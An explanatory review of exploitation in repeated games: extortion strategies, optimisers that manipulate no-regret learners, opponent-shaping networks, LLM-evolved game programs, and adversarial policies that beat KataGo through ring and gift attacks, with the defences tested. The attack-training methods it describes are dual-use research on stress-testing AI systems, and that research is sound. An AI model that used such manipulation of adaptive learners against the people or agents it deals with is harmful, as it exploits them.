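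Other memory-one strategies set the opponent's payoff directly. A player who cooperates with probabilities 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, in the order of the table, gives every opponent an average payoff of exactly 2. A learner can't improve on that, and it can't use its payoffs to find out which strategies are better. Press and Dyson point out that this player could then slowly vary the learner's payoff between 1 and 3 to reward any behaviour it likes, in effect deciding what the learner learns.

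### When the opponent refuses

A player who thinks the extortioner might also adapt can refuse to cooperate and hope for better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Refusal is pointless if the extortioner's strategy is fixed, but it can give an extortioner that is still learning a reason to become fairer. *Outlearning extortioners* calls such stubborn strategies "unbending" and argues that they can foster fairness and cooperation.

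Extortion also does badly when it becomes common, because two extortioners hold each other down to the payoff for mutual defection. When Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolution with all memory-one strategies available, it favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten. In larger populations, strategies close to win-stay, lose-shift took over. Extortioners could help these strategies spread. They earn the same as permanent defectors, so they could replace the defectors by drift, and win-stay, lose-shift could then replace the extortioners.

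*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) also finds that these strategies are not evolutionarily stable unless their users can recognise one another. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) describes a generous version that does much better. It ensures that either both players earn the full payoff for mutual cooperation or its user earns less than the opponent.

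Extortioners do not have to meet each other if they belong to one population and their opponents to another. Hilbe and colleagues modelled hosts that play against the microbes inside them. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, but in the long run the hosts evolved extortion and received more than 90% of the surplus in the illustrated case. Evolving slowly helped the hosts because it delayed a switch to constant defection. A host can earn even more by always defecting once the microbes cooperate, but a population of hosts that did so would soon lose that cooperation. When the two populations evolved at similar speeds, neither could extort the other.

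People often refuse extortion even when refusing costs them money. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which people played against a computer program without knowing it. The program was either generous or extortionate, and in both cases people would have earned most by cooperating in every round. They cooperated in 31.3% of the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, cooperation rose to 85.4% against the generous program but only to 33.3% against the extortionate one. This difference disappears when people know they are playing a computer, which suggests that they were refusing to reward what they thought was another person's unfairness.

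How long people have to learn may also matter. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) suggests that participants in the earlier experiment had too few opportunities to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played a long game and knew that their opponent was a computer. Extortion earned more than generosity, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

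### Learning with little regret

Press and Dyson's learner adjusts a whole strategy, including how it reacts to its opponent. Computer scientists often study a simpler learner that chooses one of a few actions in each round. They judge it by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, assuming the opponent's moves stayed the same. An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does.

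A learner can be misled by treating its opponent's moves as fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection earns more than cooperation against any fixed list of moves, even one produced by tit-for-tat. A no-regret learner that chooses between these two actions will therefore defect nearly always. Nobody can extort it, but it never learns that tit-for-tat would have rewarded it for cooperating. A learner that compares whole strategies can learn this, but an extortioner can exploit such a learner.

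Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, meaning they rarely choose an action if another would have earned clearly more over all the rounds so far. The multiplicative-weights algorithm, for example, chooses action i with probability yᵢ proportional to e^(ηhᵢ), where hᵢ is the total that action i would have earned so far and η is the learning rate.

Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, use the fact that replicator dynamics is the continuous-time version of this algorithm. If payoffs accumulate continuously, differentiating the formula gives

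dyᵢ/dt = ηyᵢ × (payoff of action i − average payoff)

This is the replicator equation from the first section, where η sets the speed. A population that follows it behaves like a single mean-based learner, with the share of each rule in place of the probability of each action. The current shares therefore reflect past payoffs, and an opponent can try to manipulate the shares.

### How much can an optimiser gain from replicator dynamics?

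Assos and colleagues call a player who knows the other's learning rule and plans against it an optimiser. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the value is the highest average payoff the optimiser can guarantee itself and the lowest the learner can hold it to. They show that against a learner with m actions that follows replicator dynamics with learning rate η, the optimiser can gain at most log(m)/η in total beyond that value, however long the game lasts.

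The proof is short. Let

G = (1/η) × log(e^(ηh₁) + … + e^(ηhₘ))

G rises at a rate equal to the learner's current payoff, so the learner's total payoff equals the total rise in G. G starts at log(m)/η, because every hᵢ is zero, and ends at least as large as the largest hᵢ. The learner therefore earns at most log(m)/η less than its best single action would have. In a zero-sum game, at least one action would have held the optimiser to the value of the game, which gives the limit.

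With ten actions and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is about 23 points. The optimiser gains these points while the learner is still discovering which actions are bad. Assos and colleagues prove that the optimiser does best by using the same strategy throughout the game.

A learner that updates only between rounds can lose much more. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Suppose the learner wins 1 point if the choices match and the optimiser wins 1 point if they differ. Replicator dynamics never loses anything here if the learner begins with equal probabilities. But an optimiser can beat the multiplicative-weights algorithm by alternating:

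1. The learner is equally likely to choose either side, and the optimiser chooses heads. Neither gains on average.
2. The learner now favours heads, because heads would have won the last round. The optimiser chooses tails and gains (e^η − e^(−η))/(e^η + e^(−η)) points on average.
3. The learner's totals for heads and tails are equal again, and the cycle repeats.

With η = 0.1, the optimiser gains almost 0.1 points every two rounds, or about 50 points in 1,000 rounds. The learner loses the same amount, although it could have lost nothing on average by tossing a coin, so it is exploited in the strict sense. Assos and colleagues show that, in a broad class of zero-sum games, an optimiser can make gains proportional to ηT, where T is the number of rounds. This mainly requires the learner to have at least two equally good replies to one of the optimiser's best strategies, so that the optimiser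 can keep it switching between them.

A slower learner overreacts less to each round but takes longer to abandon bad actions. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, an optimiser facing a learner with m actions and learning rate η can gain at most log(m)/η + ηT/2 more than the game's value over T rounds. With two actions and 1,000 rounds, this limit is lowest, at about 37 points, when the learning rate is about 0.037. A programmer can choose a lower rate for a longer game, but biology or custom determines how fast a population changes, and that rate need not fall when the game is longer. A population that updates once per generation also resembles the learner that updates between rounds, especially when selection is strong.

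### Teaching the learner the wrong lesson

Most games aren't zero-sum. In these games, the usual benchmark for the optimiser is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the optimiser could earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a randomised one, and letting the learner choose its best reply.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that under mild conditions an optimiser can earn almost this much per round against any no-regret learner. It plays roughly the strategy it would have committed to and waits for the learner to find the best reply. Schipper's "teacher", described in the section on convergence, uses the same idea. The optimiser can't earn more than this in the long run if the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions, but it sometimes can against a mean-based learner with three actions.

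Deng and colleagues prove this with the following game. In each cell, the optimiser's payoff comes first and the learner's second. In their proof, the payoff shown here as 0.02 is a small positive number that depends on the algorithm.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.02 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2. If it commits to playing Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 against Left or Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

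The optimiser can do much better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far and breaks ties in the optimiser's favour.

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 10 |
| 501–510 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −10 |
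| 511–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 980 | 0 |
| Whole game | | | 980 | 0 |

During the first half, Mid's total falls to −500. When the optimiser switches to Bottom, Mid becomes the learner's best action, but its total takes another 500 rounds to return to zero. Left loses its small lead in ten rounds, and the learner then plays Right until the end. The optimiser averages 0.98 points per round, although the Stackelberg value is 0.

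The learner loses very little from the optimiser's gain. Its security level is 0, and it would also have earned 0 in the Stackelberg outcome described by Deng and colleagues, in which the optimiser mixes Top and Bottom equally. If the optimiser had instead played Top throughout, it would also have earned 0, and the learner would have earned 20 points. So the learner loses at most 20 points compared with those alternatives, while the optimiser gains 980. The optimiser's gain is therefore a misleading measure of how badly the learner has been exploited.

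In other games, the learner loses heavily. Assos and colleagues describe an earlier result by Mark Braverman and others about a seller who repeatedly auctions an item to one buyer. If the buyer uses a common mean-based algorithm, the seller can capture nearly all the value from the trades, whereas a strategic buyer would keep more.

Finding the best plan can also be difficult, even for an optimiser who knows exactly how the learner behaves. Assos and colleagues proved that, against a learner that always chooses the action with the best record so far, no algorithm can efficiently find plans arbitrarily close to the best one unless P equals NP. This gives the learner little protection, because the optimiser may not need a nearly perfect plan. The proof uses short games and leaves open whether an optimiser could efficiently find a plan whose shortfall per round approaches zero as games get longer.

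### Why low swap regret limits the optimiser's gain

In the three-action game, the learner finishes with no regret in the ordinary sense. Playing Mid or Right throughout would have earned 0, and playing Left throughout would have earned −490. Yet the learner made an obvious mistake in the second half. If it had played Mid every time it played Right, it would have earned 490 more points.

Swap regret measures mistakes of this kind by the most a learner could have gained by replacing each action with its own fixed substitute every time it was played. A no-swap-regret algorithm makes the average swap regret per round shrink to zero as play continues. Here the learner's swap regret is 490, or almost half a point per round.

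Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimiser played some mixture of Top and Bottom. If the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be nearly a best reply to that mixture. The Stackelberg value is, by definition, the most the optimiser can earn from any mixture when the learner gives a best reply, so the optimiser's average in those rounds can't be noticeably higher. The same argument applies to the rounds where the learner played Left or Mid.

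With two actions, an algorithm that has no ordinary regret also has no swap regret. The only replacements are always playing the first action, always playing the second, and swapping the two, and the gain from swapping is the sum of the other two gains. Deng and colleagues therefore needed a third action for their example.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) shows that low swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient to prevent exploitation. If an algorithm can end up with swap regret R, there is a game in which an optimiser can earn R/2 more in total than the Stackelberg value would give it. The game is built for that algorithm and gives the optimiser 2ᴺ actions when the learner has N, so the result doesn't show that such opportunities are common.

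Protection becomes harder when the learner faces several contexts that the optimiser can't observe, such as a buyer who values an item differently from day to day. Keeping swap regret low separately in each context doesn't protect the learner. Mansour and colleagues define a stricter measure that does, but their general algorithm has to consider every way of assigning actions to contexts, which means 59,049 ways for three actions and ten contexts. They conjecture that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

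Even perfect protection of this kind only limits the optimiser to the Stackelberg value, which can be very unfair to the learner. If the learner chooses among whole strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the optimiser can commit to extortion. The learner's best reply is then to cooperate, and with a high enough extortion factor the optimiser earns close to 4.33 per round while the learner gets little more than 1. Low swap regret prevents the optimiser from profiting by timing changes in its behaviour, but not from extorting the learner with a fixed strategy.

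### Which learning rules does selection favour?

Harley argued that evolution should favour learners that reach a stable strategy. That argument leaves open whether evolution also favours learners that respond only to their own payoffs. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy and colleagues tested two ways of learning memory-one strategies. A selfish learner tries small random changes and keeps those that raise its own payoff. The other learner also tries small changes, but it switches between keeping those that reduce the difference between the players' payoffs (fairness) and those that increase their total (efficiency). The more unequal the current payoffs, the more likely it is to pursue fairness.

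In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating in about 6% of 100,000 simulations, and most of the other simulations ended in mutual defection. When a fair-minded learner replaced one of the selfish learners, almost all pairs cooperated. If both players start by defecting, their payoffs are equal but low, so the fair-minded learner starts to cooperate occasionally. It can then make its cooperation depend on what the opponent does, until even a selfish opponent earns more by cooperating.

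The researchers then let the two learning rules compete under the replicator equation. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their strategies. With about 60 or more, the fairness-and-efficiency rule took over even if only one player in a thousand used it at the start. It also won in most of the other games they tried, but selfish learning could survive in some where selfish learners already achieved a high combined payoff.

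The learners needed both goals, efficiency and fairness. Those that pursued only efficiency tended to cooperate unconditionally, and their selfish opponents exploited them by defecting. Those that pursued only fairness ended up with equal but low payoffs.

These simulations did not include an optimiser that knew the fairness-and-efficiency rule and planned against it. Such an opponent might exploit how the rule judges fairness, which requires the learner to know what both players earn. If the opponent could hide part of its income, it would appear worse off, and the learner might then accept changes that made the true payoffs less equal.

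Selection can also favour a learner that often makes mistakes. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe let players' sensitivity to payoff differences evolve. A highly sensitive player nearly always switches to an action with a higher payoff, while a less sensitive one often switches at random. Sensitivity kept increasing in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but it stopped at a moderate level in many snowdrift games, which have the same structure as hawk-dove.

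In one snowdrift game, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1.5 and the cooperator earns 0.1. Both earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, so each would like to be the only defector. When a player with a sensitivity of 2 cooperates and an opponent with a sensitivity of 16 defects, the less sensitive player is nearly indifferent between 0.1 and 0, and it switches to defection 45% of the time when it gets the chance. The more sensitive player then responds to the same small incentive by cooperating 83% of the time, which gives the less sensitive player the better role.

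In the long run, the less sensitive player in this pair averages about 0.74 and the more sensitive one about 0.63. Two highly sensitive players would each have earned 0.73. The sensitive player loses because it responds so reliably, much as the fast-evolving microbes do in the model by Hilbe and colleagues. But if these are the only two levels of sensitivity available, it isn't exploited in the strict sense, because matching its opponent's sensitivity of 2 would have earned it slightly less, about 0.62.

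### Learners that shape their opponents

In the studies so far, people designed the learning rules or at least specified their form. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used a neural network to find one. In opponent shaping, a player chooses its own strategy changes to influence how an opponent learns. The team's method, DUOS, plays a series of matches and changes its strategy after each, using a rule learned in training. It sees only its own payoffs and both players' moves.

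Lee and colleagues tested DUOS in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, which adjusts its strategy after each match as if DUOS's strategy would not change. Both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner was cooperating 92.9% of the time and DUOS only 16.4%. With the usual payoffs, these rates give DUOS about 4.4 points per round and the naive learner about 0.6.

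This is worse for the learner than the extortion Press and Dyson described. Their extortioner has a fixed strategy and has to leave a cooperative learner with more than 1 point per round, since the learner would otherwise do better by defecting. DUOS can push the learner below that level by continuing to change its strategy. The naive learner was clearly exploited, because always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1 point. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the start, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the changes were essential.

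DUOS behaves very differently against a copy of itself, with the two copies cooperating in 99.8% of the final rounds. Their training encouraged this by rewarding each copy for the average payoff of both. DUOS had mixed results against other sophisticated learners. In the game of chicken, where both players do badly if neither gives way, it played two programs that had trained only against naive learners. Neither they nor DUOS gave way, which lowered DUOS's score.

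DUOS can itself be exploited. Lee and colleagues trained opponents to beat it, then trained DUOS against them. In matching pennies, this reduced its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, on a scale where a player can lose at most 1 point per round.

A system can also learn within a match without changing its internal settings. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained neural networks to choose their moves from the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Once training stops, each network is a fixed rule in the sense used here, because the same history always leads to the same probabilities of cooperating. But because it responds to the history, it can still identify what kind of opponent it faces and adapt. AI researchers call this in-context learning, and large language models also do it.

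Weis and colleagues followed the effects of this ability in three stages:

1. They trained networks against randomly chosen memory-one strategies. The networks learned to identify an opponent during a match and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze one of these networks and trained a new network against it. The new network learned to extort it by taking advantage of its tendency to adapt.
3. They trained two of the extortionate networks against each other. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and both became cooperative.

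Unlike the networks in the last result, two extortioners with fixed memory-one strategies end up in mutual defection, because those strategies never return to cooperation after both players defect. The networks could respond to each other's pressure during a match, and further training reinforced the shift.

Networks that trained against a mixture of random strategies and other learning networks also learned to cooperate. But they learned to defect if the mixture left out the random strategies, or if they were given the opponent's identity at the start of each match. To cooperate, they needed practice at working out how an unfamiliar opponent behaved. That ability made the frozen network in the second stage easy to extort, because it adapted to an opponent that had already learned how it would respond.

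## Are evolved programs and trained networks exploitable, and does wider selection help?

Most of the rules discussed so far can be written out in full as a few probabilities or a table of moves. Language models can now write game strategies with more than a thousand lines of code, and evolutionary algorithms can improve them by using the language model's rewrites in place of random mutation. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such programs play against opponents that were not used to select them.

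### Strategies written by language models

The game was capture the flag between two teams of three simulated boats. A team scored when one of its boats picked up the enemy flag and carried it back to a corner on its own side. Defenders could tag an intruder in their own half, which took it out of play for a while.

The search began with four handwritten programs and ran for 400 steps. At each step, a language model received a program and its results against each training opponent, then returned a complete new version. Li and colleagues compared three systems for running the search. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve used the same training opponents throughout, while FAMOU, the researchers' own system, changed them during the search. They ran each system three times with each of two language models. They then had the resulting programs play 20 games against each of ten opponents, five from training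 and five held out.

| System | Language model | Win rate against training opponents | Win rate against held-out opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8% | 31.2% |
| FAMOU | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 52.3% | 33.5% |
| OpenEvolve | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.2% | 26.2% |
| FAMOU | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77.6% | 53.0% |

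(Three of the figures for training opponents follow from the overall averages in the paper.)

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ShinkaEvolve's programs did best against the training opponents but won only about a third of their games against the held-out ones. FAMOU's programs did slightly worse against the training opponents but far better against the held-out ones. All the programs faced the same ten held-out opponents, so the difficulty of those opponents can't explain this difference. ShinkaEvolve's programs had probably become too specialised. Four of the five training opponents match the descriptions of the handwritten programs that the search started from, so selection largely rewarded programs for beating their own ancestors.

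This is a cleaner test than the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where most of the test opponents came from the training library. It still tests only whether performance degrades, because nobody designed the held-out opponents to beat these particular programs.

### When the opponents evolve too

FAMOU differs from the other two systems in three ways:

- Whenever the search finds a new best program, that program joins the training opponents. Li and colleagues call this evaluator co-evolution.
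- The system finds the opponent that the current best program beats least often and doubles its weight in the score. If five opponents each count for 20%, the hardest one then counts for 40% and the others for 15% each.
- Promising programs play 20 games against each opponent before the system accepts them, because the usual three games are too few to judge them.

Adding champions as opponents reduces the benefit of overspecialising. If the opponents never change, a program can keep raising its score by fitting their particular flaws more closely. A new champion is unlikely to have all the same flaws, so a trick that works only on the old opponents adds less to the score. New opponents also give the search more room to improve. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve had largely stopped improving by step 280, while FAMOU was still improving at step 400.

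The evidence for co-evolution on its own is weaker than the table suggests. FAMOU played more games than its rivals in the same number of steps, so it used more computing power. Li and colleagues also removed its features one at a time, using Gemini-2.5-Flash. The complete system scored 0.521 on a measure that combines wins and winning margins. The score fell to 0.450 without co-evolution, to 0.424 without the extra weight on hard opponents, and to 0.385 without the longer tests. Only the last drop was statistically significant.

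Scores from three games were nearly useless, correlating at just 0.11 with scores from longer tests. Removing all three features gave 0.432, better than removing only the longer tests. This may be because, when a search can't reliably separate good programs from lucky ones, it promotes the lucky ones, and co-evolution then fills the training set with them. But each version ran only once, so the difference could also be chance.

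The gap between training and held-out results is a poor way to judge these systems, because a program that plays badly against everyone has a small gap. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, FAMOU has the largest gap of the three, at about 25 percentage points, but its programs win the most games against held-out opponents.

Li and colleagues also entered a FAMOU program in a 2026 capture-the-flag competition. Against other teams' entries, it came first in the contest with physical vehicles and third in simulation.

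### Agents in each other's environments

An environment can also change in ways unrelated to opponents. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2023) trained groups of 100 simulated agents to solve a puzzle, partly by copying each other. Each agent held a string of 15 binary digits, and a random formula gave every string a payoff. At each step, an agent saw the strings and payoffs of three others and chose its next string. The agents improved through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely, rather than through evolution.

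The formula changed every 50 steps in one environment. In another, it lasted for 400 steps, and similar strings had more similar payoffs. Agents in both environments learned roughly the same rule, which was to copy the best string they saw if it was better than their own and otherwise to experiment. They differed mainly in how accurately they copied. Agents from the changing environment copied each digit correctly about 99.4% of the time, compared with 92.7% for agents from the stable one. If these figures apply to every digit independently, the first group copies a whole string perfectly 92% of the time and the second only 32%.

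Ha and Jeong then swapped the environments. Each group did best in the environment where it had been trained and poorly in the other. This is probably because copying errors produce new strings to try, which helps only if there is enough time to benefit from the discoveries.

Training was already varied in that the agents met a new random formula every round, but it did not vary how long a formula lasts, which was one of the things that changed. An agent's payoff depended only on its own string, so nobody could gain by tailoring their behaviour to another agent. The agents in the wrong environment therefore performed worse but were not exploited.

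### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Researchers can test whether a program is exploitable by training an attacker against it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) with KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely.

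KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and the program uses both to search ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo plays much better than the best humans.

Wang and colleagues trained their attackers as follows:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it could no longer learn. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal settings.
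2. The attacker played against the frozen copy and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. The attacker began with random moves against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Once it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to later versions and then gave KataGo more search.

Training their first attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against it.

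Repeating the training against the patched version produced a different attack. The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched version when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched version, it won 72% of games even when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

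Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they don't beat KataGo by being better at Go in general. The result is a clear case of exploitation because the attackers gain by tailoring their play to KataGo, and KataGo would have done better with a rule that any competent amateur could supply.

An exploiter doesn't need access to the program it plays. The ring attack, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games online against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

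### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the new networks, the attacker won 47% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. The first was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The second was to train a Go program that used a vision transformer, a type of neural network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They tried this because KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judges groups of stones by a local method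 that fails on large rings.

The table shows how ring attacks did against each version after training against it. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Version under attack | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 47% | 18% at 100,000 visits |
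| KataGo, December 2023, trained on more of them | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more still | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | – | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't show a precise trend, but every defended version lost a large share of its games to a new attack. The transformer result suggests that the original type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version. A "gift" attack led it to give up two stones for no good reason. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took only 6% of the computation used to train KataGo.

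The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding the attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as defending against known ones. But the protection was narrow, because attackers kept succeeding by changing the size or position of the ring or the stones inside it, changes that make little difference to a human defender.

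I found no evidence of a complete defence since then. The May 2026 release notes for KataGo 1.16.5 list experimental support for training transformers but no new protection against ring attacks. The notes cover only the software, and the networks keep training separately, so the notes don't show how well today's networks would resist these attacks.

### What the Go results imply for evolved rules

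These Go programs came from self-play reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusted one network, not from evolution, in which a population of rules reproduces or dies out. We therefore can't infer from their win rates how often evolved rules have comparable weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused the problem, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning does little to make a program explore. An evolving population may do better because it can contain several kinds of opponents at once.

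Part of the inference does carry over, because self-play, like evolution, leaves a response untested if the position that calls for it rarely arises, and an attacker can then make that position common. KataGo plays far better than any human, yet a terrible response survived in it this way.

Wang and colleagues point out that idealised versions of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a game like Go. Real training only approximates this process, which left KataGo open to an opponent that beats it 97% of the time. Similarly, a convergence theorem showing that evolution reaches a safe rule would not guarantee safety in a real population that met the theorem's assumptions only approximately.

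Self-play can also leave a program unprepared for an unfamiliar partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a test in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks work together. A program trained by self-play scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. The partner's training was designed to keep it from simply sabotaging the game. Since the cooks share their score, the partner gained nothing from the low score, so the program was not exploited in the strict sense.

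### Programs that evolve to crash one another

Core War is a closer comparison because researchers can evolve the programs that play it. The programs share a computer's memory and take turns executing one instruction each. They can overwrite each other's instructions, and the last one still running wins. Some programs scatter harmful instructions throughout the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

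In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve a Core War program against each of 294 human-written ones. Of the human-written programs, 89% lost to at least one evolved program, but each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. Like the Go attackers, these programs won by fitting a particular target. The experiment shows that a language model can find winning opponents for most fixed Core War programs, though it tested only human-written ones.

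Kumar and colleagues then evolved programs over several rounds. Each round produced a champion, and the next round's programs competed against earlier champions. The researchers repeated this from 96 different starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs not used during evolution. The share of human-written programs that a champion beat or tied rose from round to round. One evolved program, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat 80% of them.

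### Why co-evolution can go in circles

A search with changing opponents can keep producing new programs without producing better ones. If each new program only has to beat the latest champion, the search can return to where it started, much as three rules can keep replacing one another under imitation.

An archive of past champions makes such circles less likely, because a program that repeats an old strategy must also fight the program that beat that strategy. When Kumar and colleagues increased the number of past champions from one to ten, groups of three programs that beat each other in a circle became 77% less common. The champions became more general whatever the archive size, even when each new program fought only the latest champion. This may be partly because every search could start from all the earlier champions, so good strategies were not lost.

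As an archive grows, it can also reduce a dangerous new opponent's influence on selection. If every past champion counts equally, the newest one makes up half of the opponents when there are two, but only a tenth when there are ten. FAMOU counteracts this by giving extra weight to the hardest opponent, but too much weight on one opponent could bring back the problem of specialising against it.

Kumar and colleagues also found that keeping different kinds of programs during each round improved performance. Their search saved the best program for each combination of two traits, the number of processes a program starts and the amount of memory it uses. When they kept only the single best program, performance fell, especially in later rounds, perhaps because losing programs can contain ideas that are useful in later winners.

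Champions from separate runs gradually came to behave more alike, although their code remained just as different. Kumar and colleagues compare this to how eyes evolved separately in mammals and insects. The tendency was weak, but if independent searches arrive at similar behaviour, an opponent that learns to beat one program may also be able to beat the others, much as the ring attack worked on several Go programs.

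### Generated environments and forgetting

Selection can also test programs in varied environments. One approach is to choose environments and opponents together, since an opponent may be dangerous only in certain environments. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which trains agents on such pairs.

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, had a language model write the environments as well as the rules, which they call policies. They worked with mazes that have keys and locked doors, a game of steering around obstacles, and a driving simulator. Each round had four steps:

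1. The language model wrote several new policies, and the system kept the one that did best in the latest environment.
2. The system measured how often every policy so far succeeded in every environment so far.
3. It calculated how often to use each policy so that the lowest success rate in any of these environments was as high as possible.
4. The language model wrote several new environments, and the system kept the one in which this mixture of policies did worst.

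The environments grew harder as the policies improved, and this gradual increase was necessary. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked the language model to write a policy directly for the hardest environment, it failed every time. If every candidate fails, selection can't favor the one closest to succeeding. Wang and colleagues started their Go attackers against weak versions of KataGo for a similar reason.

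The latest policy was good at the newest environment but did worse in some earlier ones. Computer scientists call this forgetting, and it happens because step 1 uses only the latest environment, so a change that helps there can survive even if it ruins performance elsewhere. The mixture avoided most of the loss by continuing to use some of the older policies.

A made-up example shows how this works. Policy A came first, and policy B is the latest. Each number is the chance of success.

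| | Policy A | Policy B | Each policy half the time | A 38% of the time, B 62% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old environment | 100% | 40% | 70% | 63% |
| New environment | 20% | 90% | 55% | 63% |
| Worst result | 20% | 40% | 55% | 63% |
| Average result | 60% | 65% | 62.5% | 63% |

The last mixture has the best worst-case result, and an adversary who can choose the environment gains nothing by switching between the two. But the mixture does 2 percentage points worse on average than policy B, so it isn't worth using if both environments are equally common and no adversary is choosing between them.

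Sygkounas and colleagues also tested the policies in environments from outside the process. In three standard mazes, the latest policy and the calculated mixture succeeded every time, while a mixture that used all policies equally often scored between 62% and 86%. In an unfamiliar town in the driving simulator, the calculated mixture scored 71%, the latest policy 62% and the equal mixture 13%. The equal mixture did badly because it kept using early policies that had never learned much.

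These tests give only modest support for the calculated mixture. The mazes were much easier than the ones the system had generated, and the driving result averages only two runs. The evidence for forgetting comes from the generated environments, which differ from run to run, so the researchers mainly report a single run.

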